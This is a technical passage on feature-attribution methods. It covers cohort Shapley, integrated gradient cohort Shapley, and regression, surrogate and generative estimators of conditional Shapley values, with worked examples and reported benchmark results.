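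Raskutti and colleagues discuss another replacement, MinShap, which takes a feature's smallest contribution over all contexts instead of the average. It is designed to give zero to exactly those features that add nothing once we know all the others. This is guaranteed only if a feature that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set. The exclusive-or violates this condition, so MinShap gives both bits zero even though together they determine the prediction.

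The Shapley average can still be nonzero when the contributions at both extremes are zero. Take the exclusive-or of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and add a copy of $X_1$. We learn nothing about the prediction by observing $X_1$ first, because we don't yet know $X_2$, or by observing it last, because we already know its copy. But if we know only $X_2$, observing $X_1$ determines the prediction. This happens in one order out of six, so $X_1$ has a Shapley value of about 0.08 when the model returns 1. If a feature has a clearly nonzero Shapley value but contributes nothing at either extreme, an analyst should check what it contributes when particular other features are known.

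## Estimating from recorded predictions by comparing similar cases

An analyst with only a table of features and predictions can estimate informativeness, because the conditional value function depends on the model only through its predictions. Write $Z = f(X)$ for the prediction recorded with each case. Then

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E[Z \mid X_S = x_S] = \frac{E[Z\,\mathbf{1}\{X_S = x_S\}]}{P(X_S = x_S)},$$

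where $\mathbf{1}\{X_S = x_S\}$ is 1 for cases that share the known values and 0 for the rest. The top and bottom of the fraction are population averages of numbers that the analyst can work out for each row. As the table grows, the averages over its rows approach the population averages, so their ratio approaches the value function wherever the population contains cases with the known values. Statisticians say that such data *identify* the quantity. If a feature is continuous, almost no two cases share a value exactly, and the analyst has to use cases with nearby values instead.

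The rows must be a fair sample of the population the analyst cares about. An example from Mase and colleagues shows why. Suppose exposure to measles and immunisation are independent, and a model predicts a 90% chance of measles for someone exposed but not immunised, 3% for someone exposed and immunised, and zero for anyone not exposed. We want to explain a prediction of 90%. If hardly anyone in the table was exposed or immunised, the average prediction is close to zero and exposure gets nearly all the credit. If nearly everyone was both exposed and immunised, the average is about 3% and the lack of immunisation gets nearly all the credit.

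The marginal value function also needs the model's outputs for mixed cases, which the records contain only if those combinations occurred.

### Recovering the effect of an input from records

Khademi and Honavar (2020), in *A Causal Lens for Peeking into Black Box Predictive Models*, propose estimating mechanical dependence from recorded inputs and outputs. They compare one input to a medical treatment, the other inputs to the patient's characteristics, and the model's output to the patient's outcome. They then apply six methods for estimating treatment effects without an experiment. These methods weight the cases so that the treatment no longer correlates with the characteristics.

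The proposal adds four assumptions. Two hold for an ordinary model: the recorded output is what the model would return if we set the input to its recorded value, and one case's output doesn't depend on another case's inputs. The third is that no unrecorded variable affects both the input and the output. This holds if the table includes every input to the model, but an analyst without access to the model may not know whether it does. In the two-feature example with 90% agreement, an analyst whose table contained only $X_2$ would see average predictions of 0.9 and 0.1 and conclude that $X_2$ has an effect of 0.8, when it has none.

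The fourth assumption, *positivity*, is that an input can take each of its values whatever the other inputs are. (The paper's condition for continuous inputs is a "non-negative" density, but every density is non-negative, so the condition should be "positive".) If two features always agree, positivity fails and no method of weighting can separate their effects.

In the first of their experiments, Khademi and Honavar simulated 1,000 cases with twelve features. The first three were all near 1 in one class and all near $-1$ in the other, and the other nine were noise. Positivity nearly failed because almost no case had one of the first three features near 1 and another near $-1$. The records therefore contain little information about how a neural network responds when only one of these features changes. All six methods found that the three features affected the network's output, but their estimates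 for the first ranged from 0.62 to 2.53. Khademi and Honavar report finding no effects for the noise features, but four of the six methods gave one of them, the twelfth feature, a significant effect by the paper's 5% threshold. One false positive among nine noise features is unsurprising at that threshold.

Another network predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from age, gender and 16 voice measurements. For RAP, a measure of how unsteady the voice's pitch is, the estimated effects ranged from about $-4{,}800$ to $23{,}800$, and both extremes were statistically significant. The dataset also contains DDP, which is by definition three times RAP, so we can't learn from the records what happens when one changes without the other. Five of the six methods estimated large effects of opposite sign for the two measures, which nearly cancel. Khademi and Honavar acknowledge that the methods can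 disagree even about the sign, and advise trusting only the effects on which the methods largely agree. But agreement is weak evidence when the records lack the necessary combinations of feature values, because all the methods may extrapolate in the same way.

### Cohort Shapley

Cohort Shapley estimates the conditional form, so it doesn't need these combinations. Mase and colleagues introduced it in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019). To explain case $t$, the analyst takes four steps:

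1. For each feature $j$, decide which values count as similar to $x_{tj}$, the value in case $t$.
2. For each subset $S$, find the *cohort*, the recorded cases that are similar to case $t$ on every feature in $S$:
$$C_t(S) = \{i : x_{ij} \text{ is similar to } x_{tj} \text{ for every } j \in S\}.$$
3. Average the recorded predictions in the cohort:
$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|C_t(S)|} \sum_{i \in C_t(S)} f(x_i).$$
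4. Put these averages into the Shapley formula.

When no feature is known, the cohort is the whole table. Learning a feature removes the cases that differ from case $t$ on that feature, and the feature is credited with the resulting change in the average prediction. A cohort is never empty, since case $t$ is similar to itself. The values add up to the average in the smallest cohort minus the average in the whole table. The smallest cohort often contains only case $t$, but if other cases match it on every feature, the values explain the average prediction for all of them.

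Mase and colleagues illustrate the method with three yes-or-no features and the model $f = x_1 - 2x_2$, which does not use $x_3$. They explain the case $(0,0,0)$, for which the model predicts 0. In one version of the data, all eight combinations of values are equally common. In the other, $(1,1,0)$ is impossible and the remaining seven are equally common.

| Known features | Cases in the cohort | Average, all eight | Average without $(1,1,0)$ |
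|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 or 7 | $-1/2$ | $-3/7$ |
| $x_1$ | 4 | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| $x_2$ | 4 | $1/2$ | $1/2$ |
| $x_3$ | 4 or 3 | $-1/2$ | $-1/3$ |
| $x_1, x_2$ | 2 | $0$ | $0$ |
| $x_1, x_3$ | 2 | $-1$ | $-1$ |
| $x_2, x_3$ | 2 | $1/2$ | $1/2$ |
| All three | 1 | $0$ | $0$ |

With all eight combinations, learning $x_1 = 0$ lowers the average by $1/2$ whatever else we know, learning $x_2 = 0$ raises it by 1, and learning $x_3 = 0$ never changes it. The Shapley values are therefore $-1/2$, 1 and 0.

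Removing $(1,1,0)$ changes only two entries, but it gives the unused feature some credit. The missing case would have had a prediction of $-1$ and belonged to the cohort with $x_3 = 0$. Without it, that cohort's average is $-1/3$, while the average over the whole table is $-3/7$. Learning $x_3$ first therefore raises the average by $2/21$. It still adds nothing once we know $x_1$, $x_2$ or both. Since $x_3$ comes first in a third of the orders, its value is

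$$\phi_3 = \tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac{2}{21} = \tfrac{8}{252} \approx 0.03.$$

For $x_1$, the six orders give

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac16\Bigl[2\bigl(-1 + \tfrac37\bigr) + 2\bigl(0 - \tfrac12\bigr) + \bigl(0 - \tfrac12\bigr) + \bigl(-1 + \tfrac13\bigr)\Bigr] = -\tfrac{139}{252} \approx -0.55,$$

and the same calculation gives $\phi_2 = 239/252 \approx 0.95$. The three values add up to $3/7$, the difference between the prediction of 0 and the average of $-3/7$.

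The marginal value of $x_3$ would be zero, but an analyst can't confirm this from the records. The calculation fixes $x_3 = 0$ and takes $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ from another case, so it needs the model's output for $(1,1,0)$.

### Deciding which cases are similar

For features with only a few possible values, the analyst can treat two cases as similar on a feature only if they have the same value. Cohort Shapley values then exactly equal the conditional Shapley values for the recorded cases. Numerical features and categories with many levels need a looser definition of similarity.

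We can count cases as similar when their values fall within a set distance, such as ages within five years of each other. This centres each cohort on the case we want to explain, except at the edge of the data. Suppose a model returns a single feature that is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and cases within 0.1 count as similar. For a case at 0.5, the cohort's average prediction is 0.5, which is correct. For a case at 1, the cohort covers only 0.9 to 1, so its average is 0.95 instead of 1. Mase and colleagues also mention thresholds proportional to the value. These become very strict near zero, so someone with no debt would be similar only to others with exactly none.

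The other option is to sort values into bins and treat all values in a bin as similar. With a five-year threshold, a 30-year-old is similar to a 34-year-old, who is similar to a 38-year-old, but the first and last aren't similar to each other. Bins avoid this inconsistency, but they separate people of similar ages on either side of a boundary. The result is exactly the conditional Shapley value of the binned features. It measures how informative someone's age group is, and the group may be less informative than their exact age.

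A few bins often retain most of the information. Mase and colleagues cite Gelman and Park, who could approximate a regression slope with little loss from the top and bottom of just three groups. They also cite Cochran, who found diminishing returns beyond five groups in linear problems, and Neuhäuser and colleagues, who found them at around ten groups in a mildly nonlinear one. Similarly, in the example of a model that returns one evenly spread feature, dividing the feature into $k$ equal bins explains $1 - 1/k^2$ of the variance in the predictions, which is 89% with three bins, 96% with five and 99% with ten.

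More bins also mean smaller cohorts, whose averages are less reliable. Four features with five bins each have 625 combinations, so 10,000 cases spread evenly would put 16 in each combination. With ten bins per feature, there would be 10,000 combinations and only one case in each.

Bins of different widths can also move credit between features. Suppose a model returns $x_1$, which is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the table includes an exact copy, $x_2$. In a case where both are 4, each gets 0.75 if we match both exactly. If we sort $x_1$ into two bins, 1–2 and 3–4, but still match $x_2$ exactly, $x_1$ gets 0.5 and its copy gets 1, because only the copy still distinguishes 3 from 4. An analyst who sorts income into three bins but matches postcodes exactly could exaggerate the role of the postcode in the same way. Repeating the calculation with different bins would show how much the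 conclusion depends on them.

Mase and colleagues accept that defining similarity is a burden, but they prefer an explicit definition to one hidden in another model. They have the same concern about TreeSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for decision trees, which groups cases partly by the values the tree was fitted to predict. In a dispute about fairness, an explicit definition lets the person affected see who they were compared with.

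### Choosing what goes in the table

An analyst can measure how informative a feature is even if the model doesn't take it as an input, just by adding it to the table as a column. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, did this to study race in the COMPAS data, although race was not an input to the algorithm. If the table is missing one of the model's inputs, two cases can match on every recorded feature and still have different predictions. The analyst then can't tell how much of a recorded feature's credit comes from its correlation with the missing input.

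The predictions are a column in the data, so the analyst can replace them with the true outcomes $y$ or with the *residuals* $y - f(x)$, the model's errors. Cohort averages and Shapley values both preserve addition and subtraction, so a feature's value for the residual is its value for the outcome minus its value for the prediction. Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, point out that a feature that is informative about the residuals suggests a fixable flaw in the model. Calculating residuals requires recorded outcomes even when the analyst can query the model, because the model can't supply the true outcome for a new input. Recorded predictions are also useful when the analyst can run the model but each run is very expensive.

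### Sampling orders

As with any value function, computing exact Shapley values takes too much computation when there are many features, so analysts usually estimate them by sampling. The analyst starts with the whole table and goes through the features in a random order. At each feature, the analyst removes the remaining cases that aren't similar to case $t$ on that feature and records the change in the average prediction. The mean of a feature's changes over many random orders is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value. With twenty features, a thousand orders require about 20,000 averages, compared with about a million for an exact calculation. Halving the sampling error takes four times as many orders, however many features there are. The analyst can stop an order early once only case $t$ is left, because the remaining features can't change the average.

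Newer estimators can use the same cohort averages more efficiently. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026), for example, fits only the part of the value function that changes sign when the known and unknown features swap places, because the rest has no effect on the Shapley values.

Mase and colleagues note that sampling works badly if nearly all the changes are negligible, which they consider unlikely and had not encountered. But we should expect this when there are very many features. If each new feature removes half of the remaining cases, eleven features reduce a table of 2,000 cases to one. If each removes only a tenth, it takes 72 features. In a table with 1,024 features, we would then get changes from each order for only the first 72 features, and zero for the other 952. We would need many orders before most features came early enough to show any effect.

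### Soft cohorts for hundreds of features

Hama and colleagues avoid sampling by letting all the features become known gradually. Each feature $j$ has a setting $z_j$ that runs from 0, when the feature is unknown, to 1, when it is known. Let $J_i$ be the set of features on which case $i$ is not similar to case $t$. Case $i$ starts with a weight of 1, and each feature in $J_i$ multiplies its weight by $1 - z_j$:

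$$s_i(z) = \prod_{j \in J_i} (1 - z_j), \qquad v(z) = \frac{\sum_i s_i(z)\, f(x_i)}{\sum_i s_i(z)}.$$

If every setting is 0 or 1, each case has a weight of 0 or 1 and $v(z)$ is an ordinary cohort average. If some settings are between 0 and 1, $v(z)$ is a weighted average over a soft cohort, in which dissimilar cases still get a little weight.

Cohort Shapley raises the settings from 0 to 1 one at a time, in every possible order. The new method, *integrated gradient cohort Shapley* (IGCS), raises them all together. When every setting equals $\alpha$, the weight of case $i$ is $(1-\alpha)^{m_i}$, where $m_i$ is the number of features on which it differs from case $t$. The credit for feature $j$ is the part of the change in the average that comes from raising $z_j$:

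$$\psi_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial v}{\partial z_j}(\alpha, \dots, \alpha)\, d\alpha = \int_0^1 \frac{\sum_{i:\, j \in J_i} (1-\alpha)^{m_i - 1}\,[v(\alpha) - f(x_i)]}{\sum_i (1-\alpha)^{m_i}}\, d\alpha,$$

where $v(\alpha)$ is short for $v(\alpha, \dots, \alpha)$. A feature therefore gets positive credit for reducing the weight of cases whose predictions are below the current average. Ordinary integrated gradients need the slope of the model itself, but these slopes are with respect to the settings $z_j$. The method therefore works with yes-or-no features and without access to the model.

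The analyst approximates the integral by averaging the slope at $R$ evenly spaced values of $\alpha$. For $n$ cases and $d$ features, the number of calculations is proportional to $nRd$, so it grows linearly with $d$ instead of doubling with each added feature.

In the three-feature example with all eight combinations, IGCS gives exactly the cohort Shapley values of $-1/2$, 1 and 0. Without $(1,1,0)$, IGCS gives about $-0.59$, 0.99 and 0.03, while cohort Shapley gives about $-0.55$, 0.95 and 0.03. These last two sets of values each add up to $3/7$.

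Hama and colleagues argue that the two methods should give very close results when the number of features is much larger than the logarithm of the number of cases. The methods would agree exactly if $v(z)$ were *multilinear*, meaning linear in each setting while the others stay fixed. $v(z)$ is a fraction whose numerator and denominator are both multilinear, but their ratio isn't. With many features, the total weight of the other cases is near zero for almost every combination of settings. The denominator is then close to 1, the weight of case $t$ itself, so the ratio is nearly multilinear.

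They prove that the total weight of the other cases exceeds a small number $\epsilon$ for at most a fraction

$$\frac{n^2}{\epsilon}\, e^{-\lfloor ad \rfloor / 4}$$

of all settings, where every other case differs from case $t$ on at least a fraction $a$ of the features. With 2,000 cases, 1,024 features and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is 0.3% if $a = 0.1$. If $a = 0.05$, the bound is greater than 1 and guarantees nothing.

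Even when the bound is small, we can infer little about the attributions from it. Suppose each of the other cases differs from case $t$ on 100 features. The total weight of these cases falls from about 2,000 to 0.01 by the time $\alpha$ reaches 0.115. At that point, the average has covered 99% of the distance to its final value, so IGCS assigned nearly all the credit while the denominator was still falling towards 1, before the approximation became accurate. The theorem covers most of the settings, but IGCS assigns very little of the credit there. A direct comparison of the two methods is better evidence.

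### How well the high-dimensional version works

Hama and colleagues made this comparison using data on electron collisions at CERN. A neural network predicted the invariant mass from 16 features, few enough to compute exact cohort Shapley values. The researchers explained 2,000 predictions and treated two values of a feature as similar if they differed by at most 10% of that feature's range.

They scored each method by how well it ordered the features. The *insertion test* starts with no known features and adds them from the most positive attribution to the most negative, recording the cohort average after each addition. The score is the area between the curve of these averages and a straight line joining its ends. A high score means the features ranked first raise the average early. The *deletion test* does the same in the opposite direction. Hama and colleagues also ran a version that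 replaces the inputs of a baseline case with those of case $t$ and records the model's output. This version tests mechanical dependence. The table gives the insertion scores.

| Method | Scored by cohort averages | Scored by changing inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| IGCS | 9.7 | 6.1 |
| Distance-weighted averages | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.3 | 18.3 |
| Kernel SHAP | – | 18.5 |

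The distance-weighted method adapts the work of Aas, Jullum and Løland to use only recorded predictions. A random order scored about $-0.5$ in the first column. The two columns use different comparisons, so scores can only be compared within a column.

IGCS reached 95% of cohort Shapley's score on the first insertion test and 96% on the deletion test, even though 16 features is far from the theory's setting. It came similarly close when explaining residuals. The conditional methods do better when the test measures informativeness, and the others do better when it measures the model's response to its inputs, so the reversal between the columns isn't evidence that either group is faulty. The scores depend only on how each method ranks the features, so two methods could score the same while assigning quite different amounts of credit.

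The second experiment used 2,000 molecules from a chemical database, each with 1,024 yes-or-no features that record the presence of small structures. The target was logP, which measures how readily a molecule dissolves in fat compared with water. Exact cohort Shapley values are impossible to compute here, so Hama and colleagues compared IGCS with sampling:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per molecule |
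|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling, 2,049 samples | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| Sampling, 500,000 samples | 0.15 | 0.18 | 74.5 |
| IGCS, 50 steps | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.5 |
| IGCS, 200 steps | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.7 |

IGCS clearly ranks features better for the same computing time, but that doesn't show that its values are close to the exact ones. Sampling gives the right values on average, but its random errors scramble the ranking and lower the score. IGCS doesn't have this noise, but it can be consistently wrong. Its approximate integral also causes a small error. For one randomly chosen molecule, the predicted logP was 1.349 above average, but the attributions added up to 1.303.

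The attributions made chemical sense in the examples that Hama and colleagues examined. One feature usually represents a chain of three carbon atoms. Its attribution was positive for every molecule where it was present and negative for every molecule where it was absent. In the randomly chosen molecule, the feature was absent and had the most negative attribution. Learning that the structure is absent does lower the logP we should expect, though a chemist might find it odd to attribute part of a prediction to a structure that isn't there.

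They also used IGCS to investigate the molecule with the largest prediction error. One structure in it had an attribution of 0.032 for the reference logP but 0.009 for the network's prediction, which suggests that the network gave it too little weight. Only 26 of the 2,000 molecules had this structure, so the network may have seen too few examples to learn from.

Another feature with a similar gap was harder to interpret. The database compresses about 45,000 structures into 1,024 columns, so each column stands for about 44 of them. This feature's column was positive for 22 molecules, but only four contained the structure found in the molecule with the large error, and the other 18 contained different structures assigned to the same column. The attribution therefore measures what we learn from the column, rather than from that one structure.

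## Estimating with regression, models of the data and pretrained networks

Cohorts shrink quickly as more features become known, which makes their averages unreliable. An analyst can often do better by fitting a statistical model that uses the whole table for every subset of features. If only recorded predictions are available, that model can be a regression. An analyst who can query the predictive model can instead fit a model of the data, use it to fill in plausible values for the unknown features, and run the predictive model on the completed cases. Researchers have also trained a network to produce attributions directly from a table of features and predictions.

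### Why regression estimates the conditional value function

Suppose we want to guess the recorded prediction $Z = f(X)$ from the known features alone, using some function $g$. Least-squares regression looks for the $g$ with the smallest average squared error. Write $m(x_S) = E[Z \mid X_S = x_S]$ for the conditional value function. For any $g$,

$$E\bigl[(Z - g(X_S))^2\bigr] = E\bigl[(Z - m(X_S))^2\bigr] + E\bigl[(m(X_S) - g(X_S))^2\bigr].$$

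Expanding the square on the left also gives a cross term, $2E[(Z - m)(m - g)]$. This is zero because, among cases with the same known values, $m - g$ is constant and $Z - m$ averages zero. The first term on the right doesn't depend on $g$, and the second is smallest when $g = m$. The conditional value function is therefore the best least-squares prediction of $f(X)$ from $X_S$.

In the two-feature example with 90% agreement, about 500 of 1,000 recorded cases have $X_2 = 1$, and 450 of those have a prediction of 1. If we guess the same number $c$ for all 500, the total squared error is $450(1-c)^2 + 50c^2$, which is smallest at $c = 0.9$, the mean prediction. The total absolute error is smallest at $c = 1$, the median, so a regression that minimises absolute error estimates the median instead of the mean.

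The regression also has to predict the model's output, not the true outcome. The two targets give similar results only if the model's probabilities are close to the true ones. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, compared the two targets using survey data on drug use. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features about other drugs. They then trained a separate forest on the true outcomes for each of the 1,024 subsets of features, and used the Shapley formula to divide the gains in accuracy among the features. The resulting shares agreed with the original forest's conditional Shapley values, averaged over the data.

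### One regression for each subset

The most direct method is to fit a separate regression for each subset $S$. The analyst keeps only the columns in $S$, fits a regression to the recorded predictions, and evaluates it at the known values of the case being explained. The empty set's value is the average recorded prediction and the full set's value is the prediction for the case itself, so neither needs a regression. That leaves $2^d - 2$ regressions for $d$ features, which is 254 for eight features and 16,382 for fourteen. An analyst who reports only the first and last contributions needs two regressions per feature.

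The regression must be flexible enough to fit the average prediction. Suppose two Gaussian features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. If the model is $f = x_1$, the average prediction among cases with $X_2 = x_2$ is $0.8x_2$, so a straight line is enough. If the model is $f = x_1^2$, the average is $0.36 + 0.64x_2^2$, but the best straight line is flat at 1. For a case with $x_2 = 2$, the line gives 1, while the correct value is 2.92.

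Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) tried many kinds of regression in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. These included linear models, additive models (which add up one curve per feature) and *projection pursuit regression* (which adds up curves that each depend on a weighted combination of features). They also tried random forests and *boosted trees*, where each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

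### One surrogate for all subsets

Frye and colleagues avoid fitting thousands of regressions by training one neural network, called a *surrogate*, that accepts any subset of features. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = E_X\, E_S\Bigl[\bigl(f(X) - g(X_S)\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

which averages the squared error over cases and over random subsets. For a classifier, they also average over the classes. Training repeats these steps:

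1. Draw a batch of recorded cases.
2. For each case, put the features in a random order, pick a random position, and keep only the features before it.
3. Replace every other feature with a value that never occurs in the data, such as $-1$.
4. Compare the surrogate's output for this masked case with the recorded prediction for the complete case.
5. Adjust the surrogate to reduce the squared difference.

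After training, the analyst masks the case being explained in each way the Shapley formula requires and records the surrogate's outputs. Only the surrogate receives masked cases, so the method needs no new predictions from $f$.

Drawing subsets this way makes every size from 0 to $d - 1$ equally likely, which matches the weights in the Shapley formula. Olsen and colleagues also tested a version that tosses a coin to decide whether each feature is known. With twenty features, only about two in 100,000 subsets drawn by coin toss would contain exactly one known feature, compared with one in twenty under the original scheme. A surrogate trained with coin tosses may therefore estimate poorly what a feature tells us on its own. An analyst who wants that estimate should sample small subsets more often or fit those regressions separately.

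Their version also adds a column for each feature that records whether it is hidden, so that a hidden feature can be set to zero without being mistaken for a real zero. These columns also let other kinds of regression act as surrogates. The analyst copies each row once for each subset, masks the copies, and fits one regression to the enlarged table. With 1,000 cases, this table has 254,000 rows for eight features and about 65.5 million for sixteen.

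### Drawing the unknown features

With query access, an analyst can estimate $v(S)$ by drawing $K$ sets of values for the unknown features, given the known ones, and averaging the model's outputs:

$$\hat v(S) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S, x_{-S}^{(k)}\bigr).$$

If the analyst draws these values without regard to the known features, the average estimates the marginal value function. To estimate the conditional one, the analyst needs a model of how the features vary together. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) developed three methods for this in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*.

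**Gaussian.** This method assumes that the features follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, whose means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$ the analyst estimates from the data. Given the known features, the unknown ones are also Gaussian, with mean and covariance

$$\mu_{-S} + \Sigma_{-S,S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad \Sigma_{-S,-S} - \Sigma_{-S,S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{S,-S}.$$

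The subscripts pick out the rows and columns for the known features ($S$) and unknown features ($-S$). Return to the two Gaussian features with a correlation of 0.8 and the model $f = x_1$, and take the case $(1,1)$. Once we know that $X_2 = 1$, the mean of $X_1$ is $0 + 0.8(1 - 0) = 0.8$ and its variance is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. The value function is therefore 0 when we know nothing, 1 when we know $X_1$, 0.8 when we know only $X_2$, and 1 when we know both. The Shapley values are

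$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 + 0.2) = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.8 + 0) = 0.4.$$

The marginal values would be 1 and 0. With 250 draws, the estimate of 0.8 has a standard error of about $0.6/\sqrt{250} \approx 0.04$, so the standard error of each Shapley value is about 0.02. A linear regression of the recorded predictions on $X_2$ estimates the same 0.8 without running the model again.

For a nonlinear model, the analyst needs the whole distribution of the unknown features, not just their most likely values. If $f = x_1^2$, filling in $X_1 = 0.8$ gives 0.64, but averaging $f$ over the draws gives $0.8^2 + 0.36 = 1$.

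**Copula.** Features such as income are often too skewed for the Gaussian method. The copula method replaces each feature value with its rank in the data, then with the value at that rank in a standard Gaussian distribution. It draws the unknown features on this scale with the Gaussian formula and converts them back. The converted values keep each feature's original distribution, so only the dependence between features has to be Gaussian.

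**Empirical kernel.** This method makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It measures how far each recorded case is from the case being explained on the known features, using a distance $D_i$ that accounts for their scales and correlations. Each case then gets the weight

$$w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{D_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. The analyst keeps the cases with the largest weights until they account for, say, 95% of the total. The method inserts the known values into each of these cases, runs the model, and takes a weighted average of the outputs. If $\sigma$ is very large, all cases count equally and the result is marginal. If it is very small, the average depends on only a few cases. The distance-weighted averages that Hama and colleagues tested avoid running the model by using the similar cases' recorded predictions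 unchanged.

All three methods are designed for numerical features, so the analyst has to convert any categories to numbers. Redelmeier, Jullum and Aas therefore developed a method based on *conditional inference trees*, which handles both numerical and categorical features. For each subset, a tree groups the recorded cases by their known features, splitting only where the unknown features differ significantly. The method then draws values for the unknown features from cases in the same group as the case being explained.

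### Neural networks that model the data

Fitting a tree for every subset becomes impractical with many features. A *variational autoencoder* can handle all subsets with one neural network model. It has an encoder, which summarises a complete case as a distribution over a few hidden numbers $z$, and a decoder, which turns these numbers back into features. Frye and colleagues add a second encoder that receives only the known features. Together, the second encoder $r$ and the decoder $p$ give the estimated distribution

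$$\hat p(x' \mid x_S) = \int p(x' \mid z)\, r(z \mid x_S)\, dz.$$

The decoder is trained to reconstruct complete cases, and the second encoder is trained to match the first encoder's distribution. To explain a case, the analyst gives the known features to the second encoder, draws values of $z$, decodes them into possible cases, and runs the predictive model on those.

*Energy-Based Model for Accurate Estimation of Shapley Values in Feature Attribution* (2024) uses another kind of network, an energy-based model, which assigns each complete case a number called its energy. The model's probability for the case is proportional to $e^{-\text{energy}}$, so the energies of different ways to complete a case give their relative probabilities. Such a model can represent complicated distributions, but turning relative probabilities into actual ones requires a sum or integral over every possible completion,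 which is usually too hard to compute exactly.

Frye and colleagues compared their autoencoder with their surrogate on four datasets. Each score below is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and the estimated value function on held-out cases, so lower is better.

| Data | Marginal draws | Autoencoder | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
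| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

Even a perfect method would still score above zero, because a few features can't determine the prediction exactly. For the drug data, Frye and colleagues could calculate the best possible score, 0.0436, by averaging over exact matches. The surrogate scored 0.0005 above this, and the autoencoder 0.0100 above. The surrogate's scores also varied less when they repeated the training. The surrogate probably does better because it learns the average prediction directly, whereas the autoencoder has to learn the distribution of every feature, including details that don't affect the prediction. But the same autoencoder can be used to explain any model of the same data, while the surrogate has to be retrained for each new model.

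On the drug data, TreeSHAP's results were closer to the marginal values than to the conditional ones. This is a problem because users might expect conditional values from the version tested, which fills in unknown features using the paths that training cases take through the trees.

In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census data, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when someone's recorded sex changed. The retrained network made the same predictions as the original for over 98.5% of people and was just as accurate. The marginal Shapley value of sex fell to zero, but its conditional value stayed similar because knowing someone's sex still helped to predict the network's output.

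### How the estimators compare

Olsen and colleagues tested the methods in simulations where they could calculate the correct conditional Shapley values. They generated eight Gaussian features, with correlations between neighbouring features ranging from zero to 0.9. The models they explained ranged from linear models to additive models with nonlinear interactions. They trained each estimator on 1,000 cases, used it to explain predictions for 250 new ones, and measured the average absolute error of its Shapley values.

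For a purely linear model with correlated features, separate linear regressions were the most accurate. When the model included interactions, linear regression did poorly, and methods that assume a Gaussian or closely related distribution were clearly the best. Projection pursuit was usually the best kind of regression for these models, especially when correlations were high. Marginal draws worked well for independent features but were often the worst method for highly correlated ones. The surrogates were generally less accurate than separate regressions.

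The first simulations favoured the Gaussian method because the data were Gaussian. When Olsen and colleagues instead generated skewed data from a *Burr distribution*, a method that assumed this distribution did best, the autoencoder generally came second, and the Gaussian method did worse. An analyst who doesn't know the distribution shouldn't expect the Gaussian method to be as accurate as it was in the first simulations.

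They also used four real datasets, where the correct Shapley values are unknown, so they scored the methods by the squared difference between the predictions and the estimated value function, averaged with equal weight over all subsets. One dataset concerns the age of abalone, a kind of sea snail, and they analysed it with and without its only categorical feature.

| Data | Features | Model explained | Best regression | Best model of the data | Marginal draws |
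|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, numerical features | 7 | Projection pursuit | 1.169 (projection pursuit) | 1.182 (autoencoder) | 8.679 |
| Abalone, all features | 8 | Projection pursuit | 1.185 (projection pursuit) | 1.180 (autoencoder) | 9.144 |
| Diabetes | 10 | Linear | 0.126 (linear) | 0.127 (Gaussian) | 0.196 |
| Red wine quality | 11 | Random forest | 0.071 (random forest) | 0.088 (empirical kernel) | 0.145 |
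| Census income | 14 | Boosted trees | 0.026 (boosted trees) | 0.027 (autoencoder) | 0.041 |

Scores are comparable only within a row. In the first row, a surrogate network tied with projection pursuit. In the diabetes row, additive and projection pursuit regression tied with linear regression.

These results are encouraging for analysts who have recorded predictions but cannot query the model. Regression had the best score in four of the five rows and was within 0.5% of the best in the fifth, even though the competing methods could query the model. However, Olsen and colleagues tuned the settings of many regressions but not those of the competing methods, which gave regression an advantage. The best regression also usually had the same form as the model it explained. An analyst who doesn't know that form can try several regressions and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out predictions.

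Surrogate networks were less reliable. The version based on the work of Frye and colleagues scored 0.170 on the wine data and 0.085 on the census data, both worse than marginal draws. In their own results on census data, however, the surrogate did best. The explained models and the scoring both differed. Their surrogate trains equally on subsets of every size, but scoring every subset equally puts most of the weight on subsets with about half the features. This mismatch probably explains only part of the difference in results. Because results can differ this much, an analyst should check a surrogate before using it.

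### Running times

The methods spend their computing time in different places. For one of the simulated additive models with interactions, Olsen and colleagues reported these processor times for 250 explanations:

| Method | Total time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate linear regressions | 0.5 seconds | Fitting |
| Separate projection pursuit regressions | 1 min 40 s | Fitting |
| Empirical kernel | 9 minutes | Running the model |
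| Conditional inference trees | 14 minutes | Running the model |
| Gaussian | 37 minutes | Running the model |
| Autoencoder | 39 minutes | Running the model |
| Separate random forests | 59 minutes | Fitting |
| Surrogate networks | 7.5 to 14 hours | Fitting |

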